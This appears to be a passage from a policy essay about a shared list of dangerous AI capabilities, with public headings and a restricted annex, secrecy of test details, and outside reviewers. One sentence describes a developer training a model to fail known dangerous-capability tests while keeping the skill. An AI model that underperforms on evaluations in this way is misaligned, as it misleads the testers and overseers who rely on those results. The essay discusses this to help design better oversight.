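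But the comparison fails in at least two ways. A known pathogen changes little in two years, whereas Mythos Preview doubled its success rate in about a month. A laboratory either has a listed organism or doesn't, but whether a model has a capability can depend on the computing budget for the test. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of its budget.

The select agents list has the force of law, so the government can inspect laboratories and punish violations, which an expert panel can't do. The government can also publish the list in full, because an attacker learns very little from the name of a well-known pathogen. A detailed description of what an AI model could do for an attacker is more sensitive.

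### Why some details stay secret

Testers need precise entries, but an attacker may also learn from them which steps are hardest and where an AI model would help most.

The risk of publishing an entry depends on how much detail it gives. Criminals learn nothing from an entry about finding "unknown flaws in widely used server software", but if the entry named the unrepaired programs that testers had used, it would give them a list of targets. Secrecy also protects the tests, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them while leaving the dangerous skill intact.

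In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for help with CBRN weapons. It also said it kept an up-to-date list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treated this list as sensitive but planned to share it with organisations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

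The current policy, version 3.4, no longer mentions the list or the plan to share it, and its change log contains no explanation. Anthropic may still keep the list, or may have replaced it when rewriting its thresholds. The 2025 footnote describes only a plan, so it doesn't show that anyone outside the company ever received the list.

### A public heading with a restricted annex

The general description of each capability on a shared list could be public, with the sensitive details in an annex for developers, government testers and approved researchers. The table shows how this might work for an entry on biological weapons.

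| Part of the entry | Public | Restricted | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model substantially helps a novice to make a known biological weapon | The specific tasks that count | Whether the tasks match the description |
| Test | The type of test, who took part and when | The questions and the pass mark | Whether the pass mark is too high |
| Vote | The number for and against | Any reasons that refer to the secret tasks | Whether the majority answered the best objection |
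| Changes | The date, and how many tasks the panel added or removed | The tasks themselves | Whether the panel dropped a task for a good reason |

Outsiders also couldn't correct mistakes in the annex. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a survey question only because they could see the wording. The institute then revised its report.

Independent reviewers can make up for some of this. For example, the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports judge whether the company had good reasons for what it left out of the public version. They must also say whether the missing material matters to any of their disagreements with the company. A panel could appoint similar reviewers for its annex, provided they had not helped write it.

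But readers still have to trust the reviewers. For its review of Anthropic, METR saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other confidential data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reported no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop AI from speeding up research further. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of those bottlenecks, so the public could not see the evidence for METR's conclusion.

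The organisers of a shared list could limit the damage by allowing secrecy only where publication would break the law or help someone cause harm. Anthropic's policy also lets the company remove trade secrets from its reports. That is understandable for a business, but a shared list should contain no trade secrets. A panel that accepted this reason would make it easy for a developer to hide an embarrassing test result.

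The panel could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single word. Approved readers could use it to confirm that they had the same version, and the public could see when the annex had changed. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether a change was an improvement, so the panel should set a date for reconsidering each secret. For example, once engineers have fixed the flaws in a piece of software, there is little reason to keep its name off the public list.
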